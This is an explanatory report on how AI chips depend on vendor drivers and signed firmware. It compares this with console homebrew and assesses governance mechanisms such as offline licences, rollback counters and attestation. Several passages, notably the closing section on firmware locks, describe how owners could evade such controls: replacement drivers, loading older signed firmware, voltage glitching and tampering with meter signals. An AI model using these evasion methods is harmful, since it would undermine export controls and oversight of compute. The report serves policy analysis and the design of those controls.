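# Vendor software and driver dependence as leverage over governed AI chips

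## What does an AI chip need from its maker's software before it can work?

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. Most large AI models rely on accelerators called graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. AMD in the United States and Huawei in China make rival chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China and some other countries, and part of the debate about AI governance concerns what a government or manufacturer can still do after a chip is delivered. A governed chip is an accelerator whose sale, location or use remains subject to rules that its maker or a government tries to enforce after delivery. Some proposals would build enforcement into the chip through a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in the chip or its firmware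 that reports on or restricts the chip's use.

Whoever holds a governed AI chip can try to remove the governance mechanism. Game consoles are a discouraging precedent, since their owners broke the locks and then ran the machines entirely on homebrew, software written without the manufacturer's approval. AI accelerators may be harder to free because they do nothing useful without a lot of software, most of which comes from the maker and is revised many times a year. If removing the mechanism also means losing that software or having to rewrite it, the holder has a reason to leave the mechanism in place. The strength of that reason depends on what the software does, where it runs, and whether the chip would accept a substitute.

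### One multiplication, from the program to the chip

The software stack is all the layers of software between a user's program and the chip. For example, a researcher can multiply two matrices on an Nvidia GPU with one line of PyTorch, an open-source framework that AI researchers use to write their models. PyTorch passes the multiplication to a library. According to PyTorch's *torch.backends* (2020), that library is by default cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed collection of linear algebra routines, while a PyTorch built for AMD's chips calls other libraries such as hipBLAS. cuBLAS contains many compute kernels, which are small programs that run on the accelerator, and selects one to suit the size of the matrices, the number format and the model of chip.

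That compute kernel began as source code for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform, which includes a compiler, libraries and a programming interface. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes how this code is compiled in two stages. Nvidia's compiler, NVCC, first turns the GPU part of the source into PTX, an assembly language for an idealised GPU. A second tool, ptxas, then turns the PTX into machine code for one family of real chips. Nvidia ships cuBLAS already compiled. Developers who write their own compute kernels run the same tools on their own machines.

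A program can carry both PTX and finished machine code. Machine code for Nvidia's Ampere generation (2020) will not load on a Hopper chip (2022), but PTX will, because Nvidia's driver contains a compiler that turns it into machine code when the program starts. Nvidia documents PTX publicly, and outside compilers such as OpenAI's Triton generate it, so anybody can build tools that produce PTX. The step from PTX to machine code is less open. In *The CUDA platform*, Nvidia promises compatibility only for machine code that its own tools produce, and rules out support for binaries that people write or edit by hand.

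With the compute kernel chosen, the driver takes over. A driver is the software on the host computer that sets up the chip and sends it work, and Nvidia's has two parts. One runs at user level, inside the researcher's own program, and the other is a module of the operating system. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced how they divide the labour:

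1. The user-level driver translates the CUDA request into hardware commands and writes them into a buffer in memory.
2. It adds an entry to a queue, giving the address and length of the new commands.
3. It writes a number into a register on the GPU known as the doorbell, which signals that work is waiting.
4. The GPU fetches the commands and passes them to its compute or copy engines.
5. When the work is done, the GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed place in memory, and the waiting program carries on.

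The operating-system module takes no part in these five steps. It has already mapped the doorbell and the necessary memory into the program's address space, which requires the operating system's privileges. Firmware runs below the module, on small processors inside the chip or on its board. It initialises the GPU and manages its resources. A firmware rule could therefore block a GPU from starting, or shut it down, much more easily than it could decide whether to allow a single multiplication.

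The table follows the same order from top to bottom. Its last column shows whether the chip itself requires the maker's cryptographic signature before the code can run.

| Layer | Who writes it | Source public? | Where it runs | Does the chip check a signature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (PyTorch) | An open-source project | Yes | Owner's computer | No |
| Library (cuBLAS) | Nvidia | No | Owner's computer; its compute kernels run on the chip | No |
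| Compiler (NVCC, ptxas) | Nvidia | No, but Nvidia documents PTX | Owner's computer | No |
| User-level driver | Nvidia | No | Owner's computer | No |
| Operating-system module | Nvidia | Yes, since 2022 | Owner's computer | No |
| GPU firmware | Nvidia | No | Inside the chip | Yes |
| Boot code in read-only memory | Nvidia | No | Inside the chip, fixed at manufacture | It performs the first check |

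Both everyday practice and experiment support the "no" entries for compute kernels and drivers. CUDA programmers routinely run their own compute kernels without Nvidia's signature. Yan et al. worked a level lower, bypassing CUDA and writing their own commands for the GPU's copy engines, and the hardware executed them. They still needed Nvidia's module and firmware to initialize the GPU.

### The driver that moved into the chip

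Older Nvidia drivers did nearly all their work on the host computer. With the Turing generation of 2018, Nvidia added a processor called the GPU System Processor (GSP) to the GPU and moved much of the driver onto it, leaving the rest on the host. Nvidia's note to Linux developers, reproduced in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, describes the GSP as a coprocessor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, and takes over initialisation and management.

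File sizes give a rough idea of how much code moved from the driver into the firmware. The website threedots.ovh compared the pieces of a 2022 release and found 44 megabytes in the core of the old closed module, 6.3 megabytes in its open replacement and 39 megabytes in the GSP firmware. The comparison is loose, because the old module also held other firmware and the GSP file served several chip generations. Still, most of the code missing from the open module has not been made public and now runs on the chip itself.

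The host module and the GSP communicate through a pair of message queues in memory. The host module places a request in one queue, and the GSP writes the outcome into the other. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted this traffic on an H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, and decoded 1,588 types of command. Anyone who writes a substitute for the host module has to implement enough of this protocol to get a GPU running.

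Nvidia also guarantees no stable interface between driver and firmware, so each driver release brings its own firmware. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* shows that on Linux the firmware files are stored on the host's disk, in a folder named after the driver's version number. New releases come quickly. Nvidia (2026) dates a data-centre driver from its 595 series to 28 April 2026, and Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 615.78.08 Linux Driver Brings Vulkan Latency, Wayland Fixes* (2026) reported that the company had reached 615 by October. Outsiders who maintain their own driver therefore have to either keep adapting it to new firmware or stay with one version. The volunteers behind Nouveau, the long-standing unofficial Linux driver, initially built their GSP support around the 535 series. A driver and firmware that match will keep matching if the owner changes neither. A frozen stack, a set of working versions that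 an owner keeps after losing access to updates, therefore does not stop working merely because a newer one exists.

### What Nvidia opened, and what it kept

In 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the operating-system part of the driver, under licences that let others change and redistribute it. Nvidia said in the announcement that the user-level components, including CUDA, would remain closed. The open modules use the same closed firmware as before, and every component has to come from the same release, so a developer cannot run this month's module with last year's CUDA driver.

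The open modules have since become the normal choice, and Nvidia supports GPUs of the Blackwell generation (2024) and later only through them. They require a GSP, whereas the old closed modules could drive a Turing, Ampere or Hopper chip with the GSP firmware switched off. The move to open code on the host has therefore increased dependence on signed code inside the chip. Nvidia may not release more source soon. Around the time of release 560, an Nvidia employee said in the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* that they knew of no plans to publish other parts of the stack.

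Because the module's source code is published, an owner can read, alter and rebuild it, so a restriction placed there would last only until somebody deleted the relevant lines. Outsiders are also trying to replace the module outright. The most recent attempt is an experimental driver, written with the help of AI, which *Este desarrollador se ha propuesto jubilar los drivers de NVIDIA en Linux* (Delgado, 2026) describes as compatible with CUDA applications.

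AMD publishes far more of its user-level software than Nvidia does, but its chips also need closed firmware. Phoronix counted about 80 megabytes of this firmware in the standard Linux collection, covering more than a decade of AMD GPUs.

### How the chip checks its firmware

A chip that requires signed firmware runs only firmware that carries the maker's cryptographic signature. The maker produces the signature with a private key, and the chip verifies it with the matching public key. If even one bit of the code changes, the verification fails. Secure boot repeats this check at each stage of startup. When the power comes on, code that nobody can alter checks the next piece of code, which then checks the one after it.

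The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Hopper and Blackwell GPUs boot. A dedicated security processor starts from read-only memory inside the GPU as soon as the GPU has power, without help from the host. The host driver then sends it the location of a small loader program and the loader's signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts the loader, which verifies and launches the main GSP firmware. Ampere chips reach the same point through a longer sequence, in which the host driver coordinates more of the stages.

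The host driver reads the firmware from disk and passes it to the chip, but security depends on the firmware's signature rather than on who wrote the driver. This is why Nouveau, a driver that Nvidia did not write, can load Nvidia's firmware. An owner can therefore choose which signed firmware to offer the chip, but cannot make it run their own firmware without finding a flaw in the checks or obtaining Nvidia's key.

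That choice makes it harder to add a rule after firmware has been released. Old firmware still carries a valid signature, so if Nvidia added a governance function to a new release, an owner who had kept the old files could go on loading them. The standard remedy is rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a counter in secure memory and rejects any firmware version numbered below it. This works only once the counter has been raised, which usually requires the chip to run a newer version once, so a chip that never takes the update can still load the old firmware.

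Remote attestation lets a distant party check which chip it is dealing with and what firmware that chip runs. Nvidia offers it on Hopper and later GPUs as part of confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data from the server's operator. According to a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, each GPU has a unique secret key burned in at the factory, and Nvidia issues a certificate for that key. At start-up, the chip combines this key with measurements of the loaded firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report. The report holds 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The checking party uses one Nvidia service to confirm that the certificates are still valid, downloads the expected fingerprints from another, and compares them with those in the report.

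An attestation check normally relies on Nvidia for both the chip's identity and the list of approved firmware. A matching report shows that the chip is genuine and runs a known firmware version. It does not show which model the owner is training or, by itself, where the chip is. An owner can also avoid the check by leaving the mode off or keeping the machine offline.

### What a large cluster adds

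A single GPU with a working driver can multiply matrices, but developers train the largest models on many thousands of GPUs, which need further software to work together. The chips have to combine their results after each training step, and on Nvidia hardware they usually do this with NCCL, a collective communication library whose source Nvidia publishes. Inside a server or rack, the data travels over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection between GPUs. Systems that join the GPUs through NVLink switches also need Fabric Manager, a separate Nvidia program that configures the connections and whose version has to match the driver's.

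In a cluster of thousands of chips, some memory, cable or board is also frequently failing, and one fault can halt a training run that involves all the others. Operators use Nvidia's diagnostic tools to find the bad part, and then they need a replacement. A laboratory with eight smuggled GPUs may never need a support contract, but an operator with fifty thousand probably would. The maker therefore has more leverage over big users than small ones, whether or not the chip contains a lock.

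### Withholding, gating and monitoring

A maker can use this dependence for governance in three ways. The first is withholding, which means refusing to supply software, updates or parts. It needs no mechanism in the chip, and it affects only what the owner does not yet have. Owners experience a milder version of the effect when a maker ends support for old products for ordinary commercial reasons. Under Nvidia's *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule*, the 580 driver series is the last to support three older generations of GPU, Maxwell, Pascal and Volta. In the forum thread *GT 1030 not supported by the 580 kernel driver*, the owner of an old graphics card reported that a 570-series driver still worked but was incompatible with recent versions of the Linux kernel. That owner could switch to the closed-source version of the newer module, which still supported the card. An owner cut off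 entirely would have had to keep the old operating system or patch the driver.

Gating means making the chip stop, or run more slowly, unless it has permission. The firmware might require a fresh signed licence every month. Where the maker puts the check matters more here than for the other two levers. An owner can delete the check if it is in the open module. If it is in the closed user-level driver, the owner has to find it in machine code first, but the file is on the owner's disk and the chip does not verify it. If it is in signed firmware, the owner has to get past the signature check. The parts for a gate already exist, at least in outline. The security processor on Hopper and Blackwell manages settings that survive a restart, including the confidential computing mode and NVLink configuration.

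Monitoring means having vendor software report on the chip, for example its identity, firmware version or approximate location. A maker or government can use the reports to see which chips have gone missing or stopped reporting. The reports don't stop anything themselves, so someone has to respond, perhaps by withholding updates and spare parts from the customer who bought the chips.

All three are weaker the more an owner can do without the maker. The chip will run a library, compiler or driver written by an outsider, if someone is able to write one, but the firmware has to come from Nvidia, even if it is an old copy. Which of these pieces can an owner replace or keep using without updates? How much labour would that take, and how much speed and reliability would the owner lose?

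## How did console users manage without the manufacturer's software?

To run homebrew, a game console has to accept unsigned code (code the manufacturer has not signed), but the owner still needs software to run on it. Commercial studios write games with a software development kit (SDK), a package of compilers, libraries and manuals that the manufacturer licenses to them. Most hobbyists had no licence, so they made their own tools.

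Homebrew programmers needed a compiler for the console's processor and libraries for drawing on the screen, reading the controller, playing sounds and opening files. On a console without a full operating system, the program also had to include its own code for sharing the processor among tasks. Writing the libraries took original research, because manufacturers kept hardware details confidential and volunteers had to work them out from the consoles themselves.

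### Tools for Nintendo's consoles

Much of the homebrew on Nintendo's consoles depends on devkitPro, a volunteer organisation. WiiBrew, a wiki for Wii hobbyists, calls it the "toolchain of choice". According to devkitPro's *About*, the group started in 2003 with a compiler for the handheld Game Boy Advance and added one for the GameCube in early 2004. Murphy, the project's maintainer, describes the tools as based on the GNU Compiler Collection, a free compiler that already supported the types of processor Nintendo used.

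The GameCube tools later added a library called libogc, which includes a small multitasking kernel and gives programs access to the hardware. WiiBrew lists libogc's functions for graphics, video output, the sound processor, the disc drive and memory cards, and refers readers to a separate volunteer-compiled manual for hardware details. When the Wii began to run unsigned code in 2007, devkitPro extended libogc to support it. The group could reuse most of its work because the Wii's main processor and graphics hardware closely resembled the GameCube's.

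*libogc* was a hobby project with a very small team. Its copyright notice for 2004 to 2009 lists only Wiedenbauer and Murphy, though there were probably more contributors, since such notices usually leave out people who sent in small fixes or documented the hardware. Hobbyists were also limited in what they could maintain. devkitPro once offered tools for Sony's PlayStation Portable, based on another group's work, but dropped them for lack of time and resources.

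### Linux on the original Xbox

Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, needed less original work because it was very nearly a PC, with an Intel processor, an Nvidia graphics chip, a hard disk and a network port. Michael Steil, a German computer science student, started a project in May 2002 to run Linux on it. By the end of July, programmers in Britain, Germany and the United States had released an early version of replacement start-up software (Webster, 2002, *Xbox Gets Linux System Software*). A year after the project began, Linux ran reliably on every version of the console then on sale.

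Steil's *Running Linux on the Xbox* explains why porting Linux went so quickly. The kernel needed only a one-byte change to work on the console, and further patches dealt with oddities such as a system clock that was off by about 6 per cent. An existing Linux sound driver worked after a minimal patch, and standard distributions came with thousands of finished applications. People used consoles running Linux as desktop computers or media players, and a German data centre ran one as a server.

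The graphics chip was the exception. The open-source driver for the Nvidia chip could speed up two-dimensional drawing and video but not 3-D graphics, the chip's main purpose. When Steil wrote, volunteers were still trying to adapt Nvidia's closed 3-D driver. Owners who wanted a cheap desktop computer hardly noticed the gap, but the owner of an AI accelerator would notice an equivalent one at once, because fast arithmetic is the only reason to buy the chip.

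### How independent was homebrew?

Homebrew depended on manufacturers' software more than its reputation suggests. In July 2002 Steil's project released a program that flashed a light on the Xbox and drew a penguin on the screen. LinuxDevices' *Linux penguin graces Xbox* (2002) repeated the claim that this was the first Xbox program made without tools from Microsoft's official SDK, which implies that earlier unofficial programs had used them. Even Xbox Linux relied on a closed network driver, which users downloaded from Nvidia's website and ran unmodified.

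Some later homebrew also runs on top of the manufacturer's operating system. devkitPro describes its Nintendo 3DS library as one for the "user mode" of Horizon, Nintendo's operating system for that handheld. Such programs can run without Nintendo's approval but still need its software.

People who wanted to play commercial games, whether bought or copied, had even less independence. Xbox games required Microsoft's system software, so they could not run on the Linux project's replacement start-up software, written without Microsoft's code. Playing them without the signature check required an altered copy of Microsoft's software, and the games still came from commercial studios.

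Online play was even harder to replace because it ran on the manufacturer's servers. Prado's *Breaking the console* gives the example of the PlayStation 4, whose owners lose access to Sony's PlayStation Network if they modify the console to run unsigned code. Prado argues that console makers added this kind of lock-in after learning that technical protections were not enough. He thinks that for players who cared about online games, the loss outweighed anything they could gain from unsigned code.

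### OtherOS and the Condor cluster

Sony's PlayStation 3 (PS3), launched in late 2006, had a feature called OtherOS that let owners install a second operating system, usually Linux, without having to defeat any protection. Sony also paid staff to maintain the Linux drivers.

Sony kept control of the hardware, however. Sony's *Linux Kernel Overview* (2008) explains that Linux ran above a hypervisor, software that determines which parts of the machine an operating system may use. To reach the hard disk, the network port or the Blu-ray drive, Linux had to send requests to the hypervisor, which rejected some commands to the drive on security grounds. Linux had no direct access to the graphics processor. A note by Uytterhoeven in *ps3* explains that Linux instead composed each picture in main memory, then called the hypervisor to have the graphics processor copy it across for display.

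Scientists could accept this because the PS3's main processor, the Cell, was unusually fast at arithmetic. It combined a general-purpose core with several simpler ones built for calculation, six of which were available to programs on the PS3. IBM sold the same chip in servers, and a centre at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained people to program it. Moss (2018) recounts in *The PlayStation Supercomputer* how the astrophysicist Gaurav Khanna built a small cluster from eight consoles that Sony gave him, later doubled it, and used it to simulate black holes.

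The US Air Force Research Laboratory copied the idea on a larger scale, beginning with 336 consoles. It justified the choice on price in a purchase request, quoted in HotHardware's *Blunderingly, Sony Nukes PS3 Supercomputing*, that compared about $600 for two PS3s with up to $8,000 for a server containing two Cell processors. The laboratory then ordered some 1,700 more consoles for a system called Condor.

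Condor came online in November 2010 and cost about $2 million. An Air Force announcement, *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010), gave the number of consoles as 1,760. *Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (Barnell, Wu and Linderman, 2012) counts 1,716, arranged in 78 groups of 22, each controlled by a conventional server. The other 44 may have been spares. According to *Integration, Development and Results of the 500 TeraFlop Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (Barnell, 2011), the consoles supplied only about half of the peak computing power, 263 of roughly 500 trillion operations per second, and the servers supplied most of the rest. Nearly all of the servers contained Nvidia GPUs.

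### What the removal of OtherOS changed

Sony had already withdrawn OtherOS, the feature that made Condor possible, by the time Condor opened. On 28 March 2010 the company announced that firmware 3.21, due four days later, would disable OtherOS because of "security concerns". The slimmer PS3 models on sale since September 2009 had never offered it. Owners of older models could refuse the update, but according to PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), they would lose access to the PlayStation Network and to any game or Blu-ray film that required the new firmware.

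Sony's leverage thus depended on what an owner still wanted from Sony. A player with friends online had a strong reason to install the update. The Air Force could skip it because its consoles were not on Sony's network and it had no use for new games. The machines it had already installed kept running Linux.

The laboratory said that Sony's removal of Linux support would "make it difficult to replace systems that break or fail", in a statement reproduced in Techdirt's *Air Force PS3 Supercomputer Screwed By Sony Killing Off Linux Support* (2010). Consoles sent to Sony for repair came back with firmware that blocked Linux. Milian (2010) pointed out in *Is the Air Force's Playstation 3 supercomputer program on its last life?* that new consoles would also ship with the update. Route Fifty's *PlayStations power Air Force 'supercomputer'* (2010) shows that the laboratory had ordered the additional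 consoles by January, before Sony announced the change, and this timing probably saved Condor.

The consoles kept working for years after official support ended. In 2012 Condor had more than 100 users, and its consoles ran either Yellow Dog Linux or Fedora 9, a version of Linux from 2008. The Air Force gave up the system late that year because it wanted the floor space. It offered all the consoles to Khanna, who took 400, housed them in a refrigerated shipping container, and still had them running in 2018. Condor is an early example of a frozen software stack that stayed useful, although its owners' needs changed little.

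Users had to keep Sony's firmware at version 3.15 or lower, but they could still install new versions of Linux, which continued to support the older consoles (Levand, 2024, *PS3-Linux README*). A change in Linux 6.5 broke the kernel's communication with Sony's hypervisor, but a developer wrote patches to fix it, and Levand published a one-line workaround for versions released between the break and the fix. Unofficial firmware also restored OtherOS on consoles with later updates (OSnews, *Linux on the 7th generation of consoles*), but too late to help the Air Force plan its purchases.

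### Do the same conditions hold for AI clusters?

Substitutes for the console manufacturer's software could be good enough even if they were slow, incomplete and written by a few volunteers. AI clusters share some of the conditions that made this possible. The size of the installation matters a great deal, so the table separates an owner with a handful of AI chips from the operator of a large training cluster.

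| Condition | Consoles | A few AI chips | A large training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware stays the same | Yes, apart from small revisions | Yes, while the owner keeps the same chips | Only until the operator adds a new generation |
| Each machine can work alone | Usually | Often | No |
| Users can accept lower speed | Usually | Often | Only at great expense |
| One effort can serve many devices | Yes | Yes, if somebody publishes the code | Yes, and the operator can pay for its own |

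Of the advantages console users had, fixed hardware carries over best to AI chips. Someone who writes a driver for Nvidia's H100 has a target as stable as a console, since a chip does not change after it leaves the factory. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, but an owner who is cut off from the company may not be able to buy those chips anyway. The programs that run on AI chips are less stable. A Linux desktop from 2003 still does what it did then, but AI developers keep changing the design of their models and often need new compute kernels to run them quickly.

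The second condition fails for large training runs. Condor's 1,716 consoles exchanged little data, so it is not a counterexample. In its text-recognition program, each group of 22 consoles worked on different pages, mostly independently of the other groups. In its radar program, each console needed 32 megabytes of data every 21 seconds, or about 1.5 megabytes per second. Route Fifty reported that slow connections between consoles limited what the researchers could run efficiently. GPUs in a training run exchange far more data, so their operator also needs to keep Nvidia's linking software or find a substitute.

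An unofficial driver must also be far more reliable in a large cluster than on a single console. If it crashes each machine once a month, the owner of a single console can just restart the console. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, the same driver would crash one of the 1,250 servers about every 35 minutes, and each crash could interrupt the whole training run. Crashes disrupt less when the cluster is running a finished model, because separate servers can answer separate users, much as Condor's groups read separate pages.

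Speed mattered less to console users because the hardware was cheap. In a radar test by Barnell and colleagues, a PS3 took about one and a half times as long as a conventional server, but it cost $380 compared with $3,000 for the server. AI chips are expensive, so slow software wastes more money. At half speed, 10,000 chips do the work of 5,000 but still take up the space and most of the power of 10,000. Whether this loss deters an owner from replacing the official software depends on the owner's alternatives. A company that can buy chips legally would probably keep the official software and accept the governance mechanism. A company that cannot buy any more chips might accept a large loss of speed, because its alternative is to have no usable cluster.

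Good performance on the Cell also took skilled labour, even with Linux and IBM's documentation available. Barnell and colleagues reworked the innermost loop of their radar program by hand, which reduced it from 96 arithmetic operations to 71 and cut the running time by about a third. David Bader, who directed the Georgia Tech centre, told Moss that a lack of programmers and programming tools for the Cell held back sales of servers based on it.

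Identical consoles existed in enormous numbers, so the same software could serve many owners. More than 15 million PS3s took part in Folding@home, a project that used volunteers' machines to simulate proteins, and two programmers' work on libogc could serve every GameCube and Wii that accepted it. Code for an AI chip is just as easy to copy. But Nvidia gives ordinary customers CUDA for free, so they have little reason to help write a replacement, whereas console hobbyists started with no official tools. The few owners who do need a replacement may also prefer to keep their work secret, particularly if they obtained the chips illegally.

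But those owners may have far more money than any console hobbyist did. An operator with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips could hire a professional team to replace the driver, which may cost little compared with the chips. The team could also build on any work other developers have published.

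## Which layers can the maker enforce on a machine it does not control?

Replacing the driver also removes any governance rule written into it. The same is true of the libraries, the compiler and the operating system, which all sit on disks the owner controls. A rule that has to survive a hostile owner must be stored where the owner cannot rewrite it, which on the AI chips now in use mostly means in signed firmware.

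In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compared where a designer could put such a rule. They planned a small, auditable processor that would monitor an accelerator from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and check its use against agreed rules. The checking code could run as software on the host, as firmware, on hardware added to finished servers, or on circuits in the accelerator itself.

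Software on the host is the easiest to deploy, because outsiders can write it without the maker's help. It can also produce reports that are hard to fake, because some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a record of the software it has loaded. An auditor can compare that record with the developer's logs. But the chip's owner can run different software instead. Petrie and Aarne therefore think host software can help verify how a developer used a chip, but cannot prevent the developer from using the chip in other ways.

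Firmware is easier for the maker to enforce because the chip checks the maker's signature before running it. It also runs on the accelerator itself, where signals are harder for an attacker to interfere with than on the circuit board outside. The drawbacks are that only the maker can sign firmware and that outside auditors may struggle to confirm what it does on a proprietary chip.

| Where the check runs | How an owner could escape it | How soon it could spread | Who has to cooperate |
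|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Run other software | Quickly | Nobody but the owner |
| Firmware | Defeat the signature check, or load an older signed version | Quickly, including to chips already sold | The company that signs the firmware |
| Hardware added to servers | Disconnect it, unless an enclosure prevents this | Faster than a new chip | Possibly only outside suppliers |
| Circuits in the accelerator | Alter or bypass the circuits | About 4 to 8 years | The chip's designer |

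Petrie and Aarne guess that designers would need one to four years to add the circuits to all the leading accelerators. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI development for an estimated 2.7 to 3.9 more years.

### Why a check in the driver is not enough

One simple design, under discussion in 2023, combines signed drivers with a periodic permission signal. Only approved drivers would run, and a chip would stop working unless it regularly received a signal from a regulator. The regulator would also track who owned each chip and carry out audits. An owner who blocked an audit or could not account for a chip would get no more signals. A data centre with no internet connection could still receive the signal, because it can be a small signed file that staff carry in.

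The driver's signature is the weak point because it has no effect unless something checks it. Linux can reject unsigned driver modules, but the machine's administrator decides whether it does so and which signatures it trusts. The chip cannot easily check the signature either. It receives the commands that a driver writes into memory, not the driver itself, so it cannot distinguish the official driver from a substitute that writes the same commands. The maker could hide a secret key in the official driver and have the chip require proof of it, but the key would then be on the owner's computer, where a skilled programmer could probably find it.

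The design is much stronger if the chip's own firmware checks the permission signal, because the chip then won't run without permission even if the owner replaces the whole driver.

A check that existed only in the GSP firmware would not bind the owner of a Hopper chip, because NVIDIA documents a setting that lets the closed modules run the chip without that firmware. Owners of Blackwell and later chips do not have this option. For Hopper, the maker would need to put the check in firmware that the chip cannot start without.

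### How an offline licence would work

Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version of such a check, known as offline licensing, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Researchers at the RAND Corporation and other organisations had already outlined the concept. The licence is a small digital file, separate from the legal permission to export a chip. It states which chip it is for, how many clock cycles that chip may run, and the licence's own serial number. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

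The chip would use the licence as follows:

1. At power-on, the chip checks the maker's signature on its firmware and compares the firmware's version number with the rollback counter.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
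3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the firmware records the serial number in secure memory and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip then works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip running at 2 gigahertz completes 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> cycles per second, so the licence lasts 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days. An operator with 50,000 chips would need a new licence every ten seconds on average and would have to automate the process. If the regulator stopped issuing licences, the whole cluster would halt within six days, unless the operator had stockpiled them. Before issuing more licences, the regulator could discourage stockpiling by requiring remote attestation that a chip had used its earlier ones.

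Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. They don't show what the chip is computing, so the meter treats weather forecasting and language model training alike. That is enough for export controls, which concern whether the owner should have a working chip at all. It also makes the firmware simpler. Petrie expected it to be easier to build than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish between types of work. Without access to the chips' internal designs, he guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

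The hardest part may be recording which licences the chip has used. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use a licence, restore the copy and reuse the licence. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny links inside the chip that it can burn but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them free. If each licence burned one and 100 were free, the example licences would run out after about 580 days. The regulator could issue larger licences, but then it would take longer to stop a chip. Petrie's alternative needs no record. At each start, the chip generates a request containing random data and accepts only a signed reply to that request.

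The basic design also discards any unused allowance when the chip loses power, which could be up to 5.8 days' worth per chip each time. That would irritate the operator of a large cluster, where servers restart often.

A chip without a licence can slow down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the final step more broadly as throttling, which might mean a full halt or a limit on one function, such as memory transfers. The RAND version cuts the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of finer controls on an Nvidia A100, which showed that restricting its cache memory could slow some AI workloads by up to 80 per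 cent.

Licences of this kind have a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which required customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel chips. But the customers were businesses that Intel could have sued for breaking the lock, so the product is weak evidence of how well a lock would work against smugglers.

### Updates as a carrier for restrictions

Petrie's firmware could in principle go onto chips that customers already own, but somebody has to persuade those customers to install it. The maker could do this through software dependencies. Suppose a new CUDA feature needs a new driver, and that driver works only with firmware from the same release. If the firmware contains a licence check, the owner cannot get the feature from Nvidia without also accepting the check.

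Nvidia's driver already ties features to firmware in this way, though not for governance. Nvidia lists several functions that work only with the open kernel modules, including confidential computing and GPUDirect Storage, which moves data between storage and the GPU without passing through the host's main memory. Because those modules require the GSP firmware, a Hopper owner who wants either function has to run a large body of signed code that the older driver did not require.

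The update could impose a more elaborate restriction than a licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of firmware that prohibits training across more than 16 GPUs, combined with rollback protection so that an owner who installed the update could not reverse it.

This kind of pressure fails if the owner wants nothing in the update. A group that serves the same model on the same chips can leave its software stack unchanged, as the Air Force did when it kept its PlayStations on old firmware. The pressure also fails if someone else supplies the missing feature. For example, an outside programmer might add support for a new number format to an open compiler in a way that still works with the old driver and firmware.

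Even an owner who wants the new features may get around the firmware if older signed versions still load. For new chips, Petrie proposes raising the counter in the factory. For chips already sold, the owner has to install the update and let it raise the counter, and the regulator then needs an attestation report to confirm it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of keeping the warranty or of favourable treatment when buying more chips. Those are good incentives for an ordinary cloud company, but someone with smuggled chips probably has no warranty and can't buy more legally.

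It is unclear how far rollback protection extends on current Nvidia chips. Petrie quotes an H100 product brief that describes a separate security device on the board, which checks the firmware in the GPU's read-only memory before the GPU starts and protects against rollback. But the GSP firmware comes from the host's disk, and it is unclear from the quoted passage whether the same protection would stop an owner from giving the GSP an older file.

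The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a more forceful arrangement in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a hardened security module that blocked it from operating unless its firmware and software were up to date. A frozen stack would stop working once the module classified it as out of date, so owners could no longer refuse updates indefinitely. Current chips have only some of the necessary parts, so this would mainly apply to future products.

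### Ways around a firmware lock

An attacker with physical access can try to make the signature check wrongly accept altered firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common method, voltage glitching, in which the attacker installs the altered firmware and disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. If the chip lacks suitable protection, the check can then pass. Designers can make this attack harder by repeating the check and comparing the results.

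Glitching one chip in a laboratory is much easier than running a cluster of glitched chips. The chip checks its firmware at every start, so the attacker would normally have to repeat the glitch each time, on thousands of chips. Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be unreliable at scale. An attacker might also interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signals. The firmware could compare several clocks and cancel the licence if they differed.

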